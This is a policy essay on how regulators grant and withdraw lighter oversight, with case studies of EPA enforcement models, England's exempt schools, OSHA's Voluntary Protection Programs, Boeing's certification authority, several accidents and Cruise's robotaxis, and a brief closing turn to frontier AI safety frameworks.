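*Regulatory dealing*, an economics paper, describes a puzzle about American pollution rules. The EPA rarely pursues the violations it finds, and when it does, the expected penalty is well below the cost of complying. Yet firms comply much of the time. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988.

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into a light group, which it seldom inspects, and a target group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the target group, and it can return once an inspection finds it complying.

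Suppose it costs a firm $10,000 a year to keep its solvent tanks in compliance. A firm in the light group has a 10 percent chance of inspection each year, and a violation brings no fine, only a move to the target group. Firms in the target group have a 50 percent annual chance of inspection and pay $8,000 if they fail. Even a firm certain to be caught would save $2,000 by violating the rules and paying the fine, so a regulator that treated all firms alike would get no compliance. With two groups, the firm has three sensible policies to compare.

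| The firm's policy | What happens in the long run | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never comply | The firm stays in the target group and pays a fine every other year on average | $4,000 |
| Always comply | The firm stays in the light group | $10,000 |
| Comply only in the target group | About ten free years in the light group, then about two years in the target group at $10,000 each | $1,667 |

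The last policy is the cheapest, so the firm complies in about two years out of twelve, even though avoiding a fine would not by itself justify the expense. The firm spends the $10,000 for a chance to return to the light group. This works only if the firm cares enough about the future. A firm that values next year's dollar at 80 cents today would rather pay the fines.

The firm also breaks the rules the whole time it is in the light group. Being caught there costs it at most the $10,000 a year it would have spent on complying, so it loses nothing by putting off compliance. Harrington's model therefore explains why a firm under heavy oversight would work to earn relief, but in the model a firm that already has relief has no reason to comply.

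That changes if the target group brings costs of its own, such as outside reviews, lost production or lost customers. In this example, the extra cost would have to reach $50,000 a year before the firm complied in the light group too. That is the $10,000 cost of complying multiplied by the ratio of the two inspection rates (0.5 ÷ 0.1). If inspectors visited the light group one year in four, $20,000 would be enough. If they never visited it, no extra cost would make the firm comply there.

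The inspections in Harrington's light group serve only to find firms to move into the target group. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) showed that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it moves firms into the target group at random and releases them only after they pass an inspection. In the tank example, a yearly lottery that moved one light-group firm in ten would leave the firm's calculation unchanged and halve the number of inspections. But the lottery would pick careful and careless firms equally often, so it could not reward firms for good conduct under lighter oversight.

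People may not calculate this well. *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) recreated the two groups in a laboratory, and participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. A simple model in which people make mistakes fitted the results better. *Regulatory dealing* explains the original puzzle without the groups, suggesting that the EPA tolerates violations in some places to get more compliance in others. Choosing between these explanations requires data from real plants.

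### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

The EPA treats repeat violators of air pollution rules more harshly. It imposes high fines and can designate them high priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effects of this escalation in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. Figueiredo, in *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?*, puts their sample at 107,705 plants.

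"Escalation of Scrutiny" models how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls, knowing that further violations will bring heavier treatment. It estimates what investment, fines and designation as a high-priority violator cost plants, then simulates enforcement that does not escalate. With total fines held constant, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep the damage constant, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519 percent.

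Designation as a high priority violator was itself costly to most plants. This cost, which the simple version of Harrington's model leaves out, is a reason to think that plants not yet in trouble also try to stay out of it.

The estimates depend on the model because the EPA never stopped escalating enforcement, so nobody could observe how plants would respond if it did. They also apply to a threat backed by inspections. In an appendix illustrating the idea, Blundell and colleagues assume that the regulator inspects every plant in every period and never misses a violation. A regime that grants relief by cutting inspections weakens its means of carrying out the threat.

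### England's exempt schools

In 2012 the government exempted primary and secondary schools in England from routine inspection if Ofsted, the school inspectorate, had rated them Outstanding, the highest of its four grades. The education secretary, Michael Gove, wanted to free the best schools from the burden of inspection. Ofsted could still visit if test results, staffing data or complaints raised concerns, or if a school changed significantly. In 2018/19 it visited 11 percent of the exempt schools.

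When the exemption ended in November 2020, 43 percent of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection, according to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022). Inspectors regraded 371 of them in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after their previous grade, and only 17 percent were still Outstanding.

| Schools | Outstanding | Good | Below Good |
|---|---|---|---|
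| 266 exempt primary schools inspected in 2021/22 | 14% | 65% | 21% |
| All primary schools, at their latest inspection | 15% | 74% | 10% |
| 105 exempt secondary schools inspected in 2021/22 | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| All secondary schools, at their latest inspection | 18% | 62% | 20% |

Ofsted's chief inspector, Amanda Spielman, said the results "show that removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", according to Schools Week's *Four in five outstanding schools lose top Ofsted grade*. The figures support this modest claim, but they are weaker evidence that the exemption made schools worse.

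One problem is that Ofsted first inspected the schools that had waited longest. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports that 40 percent of the Outstanding schools inspected in the last year before Ofsted abolished its single overall grade kept their rating. That could mean a shorter gap between inspections does less harm. But Ofsted had also held events to explain its new standard to these schools, and some observers thought inspectors had become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death. Ofsted found "no clear reason" for the rise in the share of schools keeping the grade.

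Ofsted had also changed the standard. Its 2019 framework put more emphasis on the curriculum and made Outstanding harder to reach, so a school could lose the top grade without getting any worse. Of the exempt schools, 82 percent had never been inspected under that framework or its 2015 predecessor, and about a fifth had last been graded in one of the shorter inspections of 2006 to 2009. Some schools had probably earned the grade on an unusually good day and would have been graded lower next time under any regime. Headteachers also blamed the pandemic for the lower grades.

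These explanations are less convincing for schools that fell below Good, because a stricter standard for the top grade does not lower a school by two grades. Exempt primary schools were twice as likely to be below Good as primary schools generally, while exempt secondary schools were about as likely as secondary schools generally. Ofsted warns that the groups are not directly comparable. Still, some of the primary schools had very likely become much worse without anyone noticing.

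Ofsted's risk assessments were meant to catch Outstanding schools that declined while exempt from routine inspection, but schools with no warning signs seem to have been about as likely to have declined as schools with them. During the exemption, Ofsted made 2,900 visits to Outstanding schools, mostly because something had raised concern, and 20 percent of the visits ended in a grade below Good. The schools inspected in 2021/22 had passed the risk assessments many times, and 21 percent of them were below Good. The comparison is rough because the years and standards differ.

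Safeguarding, the protection of children from harm, held up much better. Inspectors judged it effective in 97 percent of the schools. Safeguarding concerns could trigger a visit throughout the exemption, and parents and staff are more likely to complain about a danger to a child than about a weak curriculum. This may explain the difference, although schools of any kind may rarely fail on safeguarding.

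The government said in Education Hub's *88% of schools now rated good or outstanding* (2022) that it ended the exemption because the exemption had denied parents up-to-date information and left many schools without "the challenge that regular inspection provides". Another drawback was that nobody could measure the exemption's effects, because Ofsted could not say when the schools had declined or under which headteacher.

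### American workplaces with a good record

Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has exempted some workplaces from routine inspections through its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). After an employer applies, a team of three to five people spends about four days at the site checking its safety management and injury records. The site's injury rates must be below the industry average. OSHA still inspects approved sites after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. Sites at the top level, called Star, get another team visit every three to five years.

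Measured by how often inspectors visit, sites in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) are hardly under lighter oversight. OSHA made 17,170 planned inspections in fiscal 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025), and the United States has more than eight million workplaces. At that rate, the average workplace could go more than a century without a planned inspection, though dangerous industries get more of them. VPP sites do avoid unannounced visits from inspectors who can fine them. OSHA's enforcement staff cannot use what a VPP team finds unless the site refuses to fix a hazard.

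*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 30 sites in the programme where 32 workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's VPP files did not record what its regional staff had done about any of the deaths. GAO learned from interviews that 17 sites had stayed in the programme until their next regular visit, including one with three separate fatal accidents and one that inspectors had cited for seven serious violations. Five sites withdrew, five went on conditional status for a year, and three were still awaiting the end of an investigation.

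A threat to withdraw relief deters firms only to the extent that the regulator is likely to carry it out. Of the 27 sites whose cases were settled, ten lost something. In Harrington's model, acting on about a third of failures has the same effect as inspecting a third as often, so the extra cost of being in the target group must be nearly three times as high before firms under relief comply.

The auditors also found that 12 percent of sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One site had a rate of 10.0, compared with an average of 2.4. The figures that sites reported differed from those of OSHA's visitors in 35 percent of the cases that the auditors could compare. Some employees said managers used the injury targets to press workers not to report injuries.

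None of this proves that VPP sites were more dangerous than others. The 32 deaths work out at roughly one a year per 100,000 workers, several times lower than the national rate, though the regions may have missed some deaths and the mix of industries differs from the national one. OSHA defended the programme by noting that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages, but sites need low rates to get in, so the gap could exist before they join. OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. Only 34 percent of members completed a Gallup survey that OSHA had commissioned, and nobody checked their answers. It is therefore unknown whether the relief improved or worsened safety.

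The programme had also grown beyond OSHA's capacity to supervise it, from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. During that time, OSHA's head office set its regional offices yearly targets for recruiting more sites.

### What changed after the audit

OSHA responded within three months with a memorandum from its acting head, which ordered regional offices to improve how they ran VPP (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative journalism group, reported that more than 80 workers had died at VPP sites since 2000 (HuffPost, *Safety Program That Lets Companies Police Themselves Has Serious Problems, Audit Finds*), and further official reviews followed.

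The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 157 of the program's 1,834 sites had injury rates above the industry average and that another 79 had stayed in after citations for serious, wilful or repeated violations. Visits to 200 sites were overdue. OSHA's policy let a site with high rates remain for up to six years, and the agency kept its data in at least 11 databases that did not agree. OSHA responded that injury rates were only one sign of a site's safety and that the vast majority of members were exemplary.

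The current rules are stricter about deaths. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), a site becomes inactive within 30 days of reporting a death. If the death was work-related and OSHA issues citations, the region must begin terminating the site's membership unless a review and a meeting with the employer persuade it not to, in which case it must tell the national office that it is taking no further action. A terminated site cannot reapply for three years.

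The same manual, in force since June 2026, also introduces Elite status for sites with at least 15 years in VPP. OSHA revisits Elite sites every seven to eight years instead of every three to five. To qualify, a site must also have gone five years without a work-related death, a serious citation or an injury rate above the industry average. If it breaks a condition, it returns to the shorter interval within 30 days and must meet the conditions for another five years to regain the longer one.

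These triggers are clear and far better than the loose discretion of 2009, but they depend on somebody finding the problem. The injury rates come from the site's own records, and a site that gets no routine inspections receives few citations whether or not it is safe. If safety starts to decline at a random moment between visits, the average delay before OSHA's next visit rises from about two years to nearly four. OSHA will evaluate Elite after five years, but the manual mentions ending it only if too few sites join or qualify.

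The longer interval is partly meant to save resources. OSHA said in a request for ideas that VPP "has stretched OSHA resources", according to Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP*. VPP took staff away from worse firms because each new member needed a team visit that an ordinary workplace would not have received, whereas regulators usually hope that lighter oversight will free staff for those firms.

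The EPA ran a similar programme, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. Members promised to go beyond the legal requirements, and in return the agency gave them public recognition and made them a low priority for routine inspection. Coglianese and Nash found little sign that members had better environmental records than comparable non-member plants. Members stood out more for their eagerness to engage with government and the public. If so, the EPA was partly rewarding firms for volunteering, which is a poor guide to whether they need close oversight.

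### What to keep while the rules are light

Relief can cut inspections a great deal, but a regulator should keep some visits that don't depend on the firm's record. Random checks give a firm under relief some chance of being caught, which any threat of punishment needs to work, and they show how firms under relief are doing as a group. If Ofsted had revisited a random 5 percent of its exempt schools each year, it would have made about 170 visits a year, enough to estimate the share still deserving the top grade to within about eight percentage points. It could have compared the results with those of other schools inspected that year under the same standard, and would have avoided most of the arguments about which schools were inspected first.

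The regulator also needs to hear from people outside the firm's management. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017) reports an audit prompted by a hotline complaint about a contract worker's death at a VPP site. The auditors followed up on 23 deaths and catastrophes among contract workers, according to Safety+Health's *VPP and contract workers*. To protect whistleblowers, OSHA's current manual requires a site's automatic removal from VPP if the agency makes a final finding that the site retaliated against one. But a firm that loses lighter oversight when its injury count rises has a reason to discourage reports, as some VPP workers said their managers did. Regulators can reduce that incentive by punishing firms more heavily for concealing an injury than for the injury itself.

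Complaints cannot replace random checks, because people complain only about problems they can see and recognise. Parents at exempt schools could complain for over a decade, yet many of the schools that fell below Good were never flagged.

Relief should also expire. Outstanding grades had no expiry date, and 1,400 schools kept theirs through all eight years without a visit. Many had become academies, which are legally new schools free of local authority control, but the government let them inherit the exemption. OSHA is stricter about such changes. If a VPP site moves or changes owner and keeps fewer than three-quarters of its staff, it must withdraw and apply again.

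How long relief should last depends on how quickly firms decline. If every exempt school had the same yearly chance of falling below Good and none recovered, a chance of about 1.8 percent a year would explain why 21 percent had fallen after 13 years. A five-year limit would then have caught the decline when about 9 percent had fallen. A regulator could set its limit by deciding how large that share can safely get. For a hazard that could kill thousands of people, the share would have to be much smaller than 9 percent.

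The limit must also take effect automatically. In fiscal 2012 OSHA was late in revisiting 11 percent of its VPP sites, and those sites kept their relief in the meantime. If relief instead lapsed on the due date, firms would have a strong reason to press the regulator to visit on time.

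## Tightening after a failure, and relaxing again

Regulatory relief without an expiry date lasts until an official ends it. After the accidents below, officials had no formula for this decision and sometimes had to make it before they knew what had gone wrong. They also had to decide whether to tighten the rules for one company or its whole industry, and when to trust the company again.

### What the FAA let Boeing certify

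A new airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes how the FAA came to delegate much of this work to manufacturers. Boeing had authority to do all three kinds of certification work through a unit of its own employees, who act for the FAA although Boeing pays them.

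The FAA argued that delegating routine tasks let its own staff concentrate on critical and novel ones. Unlike ETOPS approval, this authority did not depend on a measured safety record. In 2015 government auditors found that the FAA had no thorough way to determine how many staff it needed to oversee the companies. The same year Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses, partly by promising to build a safety management system, and it kept its delegated authority.

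Congress wanted the FAA to delegate more to companies. A law approved on 5 October 2018 told the agency to "delegate fully" the functions that a company was authorised to perform, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Twenty-four days later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when it should not have. Regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, more than four months after the first. Prosecutors later charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and the company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

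On 26 November 2019 the FAA also took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. According to Fortune (2019), the FAA explained that Boeing had stored far more undelivered aircraft than anyone had foreseen when the agency delegated the task. In a letter quoted by AIN (2019), the FAA said it would keep the authority until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes" and stable delivery processes.

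Those conditions concern the factory, but the crashes came from the design. An inspector checking a new MAX against its approved design in 2018 would have passed it, because the software was part of that design. The grounding dealt with the cause of the crashes by keeping the aircraft out of service for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Taking over the final certificates dealt with a different risk, that aircraft parked for months might not be fit to deliver.

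Congress tightened oversight of aircraft design in a law signed on 27 December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The law removed the FAA's duty to delegate fully and repealed targets for speeding up certification. It also made it unlawful to put undue pressure on company employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and ordered the agency to require safety management systems from manufacturers that hold both type and production certificates. These changes applied to the whole industry, and the FAA did not issue the final rule on safety management systems until April 2024.

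### An early attempt to give the authority back

On 15 February 2022, the FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787. Boeing had found gaps in the fuselage that workers had not filled properly, and it had paused deliveries in 2020. This time the FAA withdrew the authority relevant to the failure, since the aircraft did not conform to their design.

In August 2023 FAA officials asked to return the authority for both aircraft. They had done more than 900 airworthiness inspections, and the official who drafted the request reported a steady improvement in quality. But auditors at the US Department of Transportation found that, in the official's own data, the average number of issues per 737 inspection had been rising by 0.091 a month since December 2020, or nearly three more issues per aircraft in total (DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying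 and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787.

The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them. The managers behind the request also did not know that colleagues were investigating complaints of undue pressure on Boeing's certifying staff. The FAA had closed 14 of 34 such complaints, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Pressure is most likely at a final inspection, because the airworthiness certificate is the last step before Boeing can deliver the aircraft.

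The rising defect count that the auditors found cannot support a claim of steady improvement. The count may have risen because FAA inspectors became better at finding defects over those 31 months, while the aircraft stayed the same, but nobody at the FAA had offered evidence for this.

### The door plug

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines fit an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and nobody was sitting in the two seats nearest the hole.

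NTSB (2025), the final report of the US accident investigators, reconstructs what happened in Boeing's factory. On 18 September 2023 workers opened the plug so that a contractor could replace damaged rivets. Opening it meant removing four bolts, and Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have made a quality inspector check the bolts afterwards, but nobody created one. Somebody closed the plug the next evening, when no specialist door staff were on duty, and a photograph taken that evening shows no bolts in the three visible positions. On 20 September an inspector signed off the related work order by checking that each step had a signature, without looking at the aircraft. By then the interior wall panels covered the plug.

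Boeing delivered the aircraft at the end of October. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026) points out that the FAA had issued the certificate for every 737 MAX itself since 2019, including this one. The airline blog uses this to argue that the certificate was never the main problem. It is right about this accident, because a missing record left the final inspectors nothing to follow up and a wall panel hid the missing bolts.

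The FAA's factory audits had a better chance of finding the weakness but also missed it. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023 the agency did more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, though its policy required only 54. Inspectors relied largely on their own experience to choose what to inspect. They also rarely worked outside the first shift on weekdays, and the door plug was closed during the second shift.

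In June 2023 Boeing began a risk assessment of its part-removal process because of recurring problems, and it was still working on the assessment when the door plug blew out. *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (NTSB, 2025) concludes that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" lapses in that process.

The day after the blowout, the FAA issued an emergency directive on aircraft with the same plug, according to testimony published by the Department of Transportation. It also capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, and senior officials began meeting with Boeing weekly to review its performance figures. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that the agency raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing the production lines. The cap limited how many aircraft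 Boeing could build while its quality was in doubt, which the certificate authority had never done.

### What alternating weeks can show

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical assembly stages. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" from the two sets of inspectors, and that Boeing would regain full authority to issue the certificates from 20 July. Boeing had been without full authority for more than six and a half years on the 737 MAX and nearly four and a half on the 787.

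Alternating weeks is a good design, and it allowed a comparison that officials in 2023 did not have. Both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a general improvement in quality or a bad batch of parts would have affected both counts about equally. If Boeing's inspectors had been overlooking many ordinary defects, their count should have been visibly lower.

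However, the FAA's announcement gives no counts and doesn't define "comparable". The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare, serious defects. If Boeing built the 737 MAX at 42 a month for eight months, it made 336 aircraft, or 168 for each set of inspectors, which is enough to reveal a moderate difference in common defects. But even if Boeing's inspectors missed no such rare defects in 168 aircraft, the 3/n bound would still allow a miss in one aircraft out of 56.

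Matching counts also don't show whether the two groups found the same defects, and they can't reveal defects that neither group was able to see, such as the door plug's. A stronger trial would have had both groups inspect the same aircraft separately. Suppose the FAA's inspectors found 200 defects, Boeing's found 180, and 150 were on both lists. Boeing's staff would then have caught 75 percent of the defects the FAA found. If they caught 75 percent of all defects, there would be 240 in total. The two groups together would have found 230 of them and missed ten. This estimate assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, so it would still leave out hidden ones, but it would show much more than two similar totals.

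Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff and that the company would gain from a good result, so they had strong reasons to be thorough for those eight months. The trial cannot show how they will behave in three years if a delivery is late. The FAA will keep auditing the factory, but it did not say in its announcement what result would make it end the delegation again.

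Returning the authority was still reasonable. The FAA's final inspections missed the door plug defect, and inspectors are more likely to catch the next defect if they spend those hours on the assembly line, including on the second shift. But the trial covered finished aircraft, so it doesn't show whether Boeing's staff should approve parts of a new design, which was the delegation at issue in the two crashes.

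### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. Its horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that sets the angle of the nose, moved on a long screw running through a nut. The nut's threads had worn away because they had too little grease, and they stripped in flight.

The airline had lengthened the greasing interval in steps, from every 1,000 flight hours in 1987 to every eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours, in 1996. It also lengthened the interval between checks for thread wear, from about 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to 30 months, or about 9,550 flight hours, in 1996. The FAA accepted these changes, and the manufacturer had lengthened its own recommended intervals.

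The NTSB's report on the crash, adopted in December 2002, named the longer greasing interval as a direct cause of the wear and the longer checking interval as the reason nobody found it. It recommended that the FAA look for other critical maintenance tasks whose intervals airlines had extended without adequate technical data. Safe flight on a 1,000-hour interval is some evidence that 1,000 hours is safe, but it is much weaker evidence for 2,550 hours, because the wear may speed up once the grease is gone.

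That seems to have happened here. Engineers expected the threads to wear by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, but on this aircraft they wore about twelve times as fast. Mechanics last measured the wear in September 1997. Their first reading was at the limit of 0.040 inch, but they measured again, got 0.033 and returned the aircraft to service. It flew almost 8,900 more hours before the crash. At the faster rate, mechanics checking 2,000 hours later would have found about 0.057 inch, well over the limit.

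The FAA tightened the rule eleven days after the crash. It ordered every airline flying that family of aircraft to inspect the screw within 72 hours, and set maximum intervals of 650 flight hours for greasing and 2,000 for the wear check. Those limits were still in force when the NTSB reported nearly three years later. In June 2000 the FAA also proposed suspending Alaska's approval to do heavy maintenance, but within weeks it accepted a plan for improvements instead.

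### Offshore wells after Deepwater Horizon

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and cutting blades on top of an oil well, meant to seal the well if oil or gas escapes under pressure. In 1998 the Minerals Management Service, then the US offshore regulator, let operators test the device's pressure seals every 14 days instead of every seven. The agency relied on a study that found no significant difference in reliability between the two intervals.

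In April 2010, gas surged up a well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The longer test interval probably played little part in the accident. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this, and the blowout preventer's blades did not seal the well. Federal rules did not require that pressure test or say how to carry it out. The problem was mostly that the regulator had never written such rules and, as a presidential commission found, was short of staff and expertise.

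Five weeks after the explosion, the government announced a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the halt in June, and the government issued a new version in July and lifted it in October. That month it also issued rules requiring operators to run the missing pressure test, have outside engineers check well designs, and adopt safety management systems, which had been voluntary.

The main rule on blowout preventers took six years and was issued in April 2016. It required equipment with more cutting power, a full inspection every five years, and checks by government-approved outside bodies. The successor agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, revised the rule in May 2019. The revision left about 80 percent of the provisions unchanged, but dropped the plan for the agency to approve the outside bodies itself and let operators apply to test blowout preventers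 every 21 days if they monitored the equipment's condition. In August 2023 the agency tightened some provisions again, requiring operators to send data on equipment failures directly to the government and preventers to be able to seal the well at all times.

The 21-day option resembles properly earned relief because the operator has to supply data on the equipment in exchange. The other 2019 changes are harder to connect to results. The rule had been in force for less than three years, and disasters on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are so rare that three years without one is almost no evidence of safety. The 2016, 2019 and 2023 versions each came from a different president's administration, which probably explains more of the differences between them than any change in well safety.

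### Cruise's robotaxis

On 10 August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already approved the cars. Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. One commissioner who voted in favour acknowledged that the data to judge such cars against human drivers did not yet exist. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that showing a human-level death rate would take 275 million miles, so Cruise's first million were too few to show whether its cars matched human drivers on deaths.

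A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation.

On 2 October a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her badly. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, and on the same day the utilities commission suspended the permit it had issued.

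The DMV gave two reasons, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full recording in meetings with regulators but that poor internet connections had interfered. Employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

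The accident alone might have led to another cut in Cruise's fleet, although the injuries were far worse than in August. The missing information made a partial response much harder, because a regulator that halves a fleet relies on the company to report how the remaining cars perform, and the DMV could no longer rely on Cruise for that. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor in the city, kept its permits.

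Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days and recalled the software on 950 cars. In 2024 it put cars with human safety drivers back on the road in several cities, but it never regained its California driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### Did the rules tighten, and did it last?

The table compares these cases with earlier ones in which a failure, or evidence of decline, raised doubts about light or trusting oversight. After workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the NRC kept the plant shut until March 2004. In February 2003 it also ordered regular lid inspections at every American plant of the same basic type.

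| Case | What tightened | How fast | For whom | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's leaky buildings | Control of builders and certifiers | About ten years after the first signs, two after the crisis broke | Whole industry | Yes, though the law still sets required results |
| Volkswagen | Road limits on diesel exhaust in Europe | Within a year of the company's admission | Whole industry | Yes, and later regulations widened the tests |
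| 787s with Trent engines | Permitted diversion time | Four months after two engine failures | All airlines with the affected engines | Until new blades solved the problem |
| Davis-Besse | A shutdown, then lid inspections | At once for the plant, eleven months for others | One plant, then all similar ones | The lid inspections did, but the NRC cut general inspection hours in 2026 |
| Outstanding schools in England | Routine inspection | Eight years after the exemption began | All exempt schools | Yes |
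| Deaths at VPP sites, 2003 to 2008 | Ten of 27 sites withdrew or went on probation, and 17 saw no change | Varied | Single sites | Probation lasted a year |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Grounding, then certificates, then the law | Three days, eight months and 21 months after the second crash | One model and one firm, then manufacturers generally | The firm regained its authority in 2025 and 2026, and the law remains |
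| Boeing 787 | Airworthiness certificates | Two to three years after the defects came to light | One firm | Until 2025 and 2026 |
| Alaska 261 | Greasing and inspection intervals | Eleven days | All airlines with that family of aircraft | Still in force in December 2002 |
| Deepwater Horizon | A drilling halt, then new rules | Five weeks, then six months to six years | Whole industry | Officials lifted the halt after five months, eased some rules in 2019 and tightened some in 2023 |
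| Cruise | Driverless permits | 22 days | One firm | The firm closed the business before regaining them |

Officials acted fastest when they could suspend an existing permit or order an immediate inspection. When they needed new general rules or a new law, it took from months to a decade. How a restriction ended also depended on its type. The limit on 787 diversions ended when Rolls-Royce fixed the blades, and Boeing's restriction ended after an imperfect trial. The offshore rules set no conditions for relaxing them, so each new administration could reopen them.

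Almost every row contains some tightening, largely because reporters and official inquiries write about failures that provoke a response. If a regulator does nothing after an accident, the case may leave only a line in a file. The deaths at VPP sites are the best check on this, because GAO's auditors selected those cases because someone had died, regardless of how OSHA reacted. Officials reduced a site's relief, or the site gave it up, in ten of the 27 settled cases, or 37 percent.

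Relief that works is recorded even less often. Suppose a regulator relaxes the rules for 1,000 firms and five of them have a serious accident, while 1,000 similar firms under full rules have ten. The firms with relief are safer, but a researcher who collected accidents under relief would find the five accidents and nothing about the other 995 firms. The table therefore cannot show whether relief makes accidents more likely. That would require knowing how many firms had relief, for how long, and how similar firms without it fared.

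Even a careful search of records can have this fault. After the door-plug blowout, Boeing looked for earlier occasions when workers had opened such a plug and found 62, all with the proper paperwork. But the search could not have found an opening that nobody had recorded.

### What researchers have found about rules after disasters

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, examines how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. In its case studies, crises did not consistently lead to tighter regulation. Some led to new laws or agencies, others to modest adjustments, and countries drew different lessons from the same event. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, Germany brought forward the closure of its reactors, while the United States kept its plants running and required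 extra emergency equipment. The response depends partly on how people explain the disaster and on the interests and institutions already in place. One chapter compares one-off commissions of inquiry with permanent safety boards such as the NTSB, which can investigate small accidents as well as famous ones and follow up their recommendations for years.

The cases in the table fit that account. Alaska 261 had a clear physical cause, and the FAA, which already had the power to order inspections, set new limits in eleven days. The 737 MAX case involved software, pilot training, the company's honesty and the FAA's own delegation, and the response came in pieces over several years.

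No affordable set of rules reduces risk to zero, so a disaster can happen under sensible regulation, and a period without one can be luck. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese make this point in "Oversight in Hindsight", a chapter of the 2012 book *Regulatory Breakdown*, because people tend to assume after a calamity that the regulator must have failed. They argue that a regulator's performance has to be judged over all the activity it oversees. This is a good reason not to rewrite a regime because of one accident, but it is a less persuasive defence of a regulator that had the warning signs beforehand, as the NTSB found with Boeing's part removals.

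It also counts against relaxing a rule quickly. If one disaster is poor evidence that a rule was too light, a few years without one are also poor evidence that the rule has become too heavy. ETOPS largely avoids reading too much into either, because the FAA counts engine-hours as well as shutdowns, so its record includes the uneventful flights.

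## What frontier AI developers are required to do now

No American statute requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier AI model. Boeing's aircraft, by contrast, could not fly without the FAA's approval, so the agency could ground them within days. Lawmakers have mostly required AI developers to write a safety framework (a published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks), follow it and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around this approach. Of the four kinds of rule, this is management-based regulation, with a few prescriptive details such as reporting deadlines.

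### The state laws

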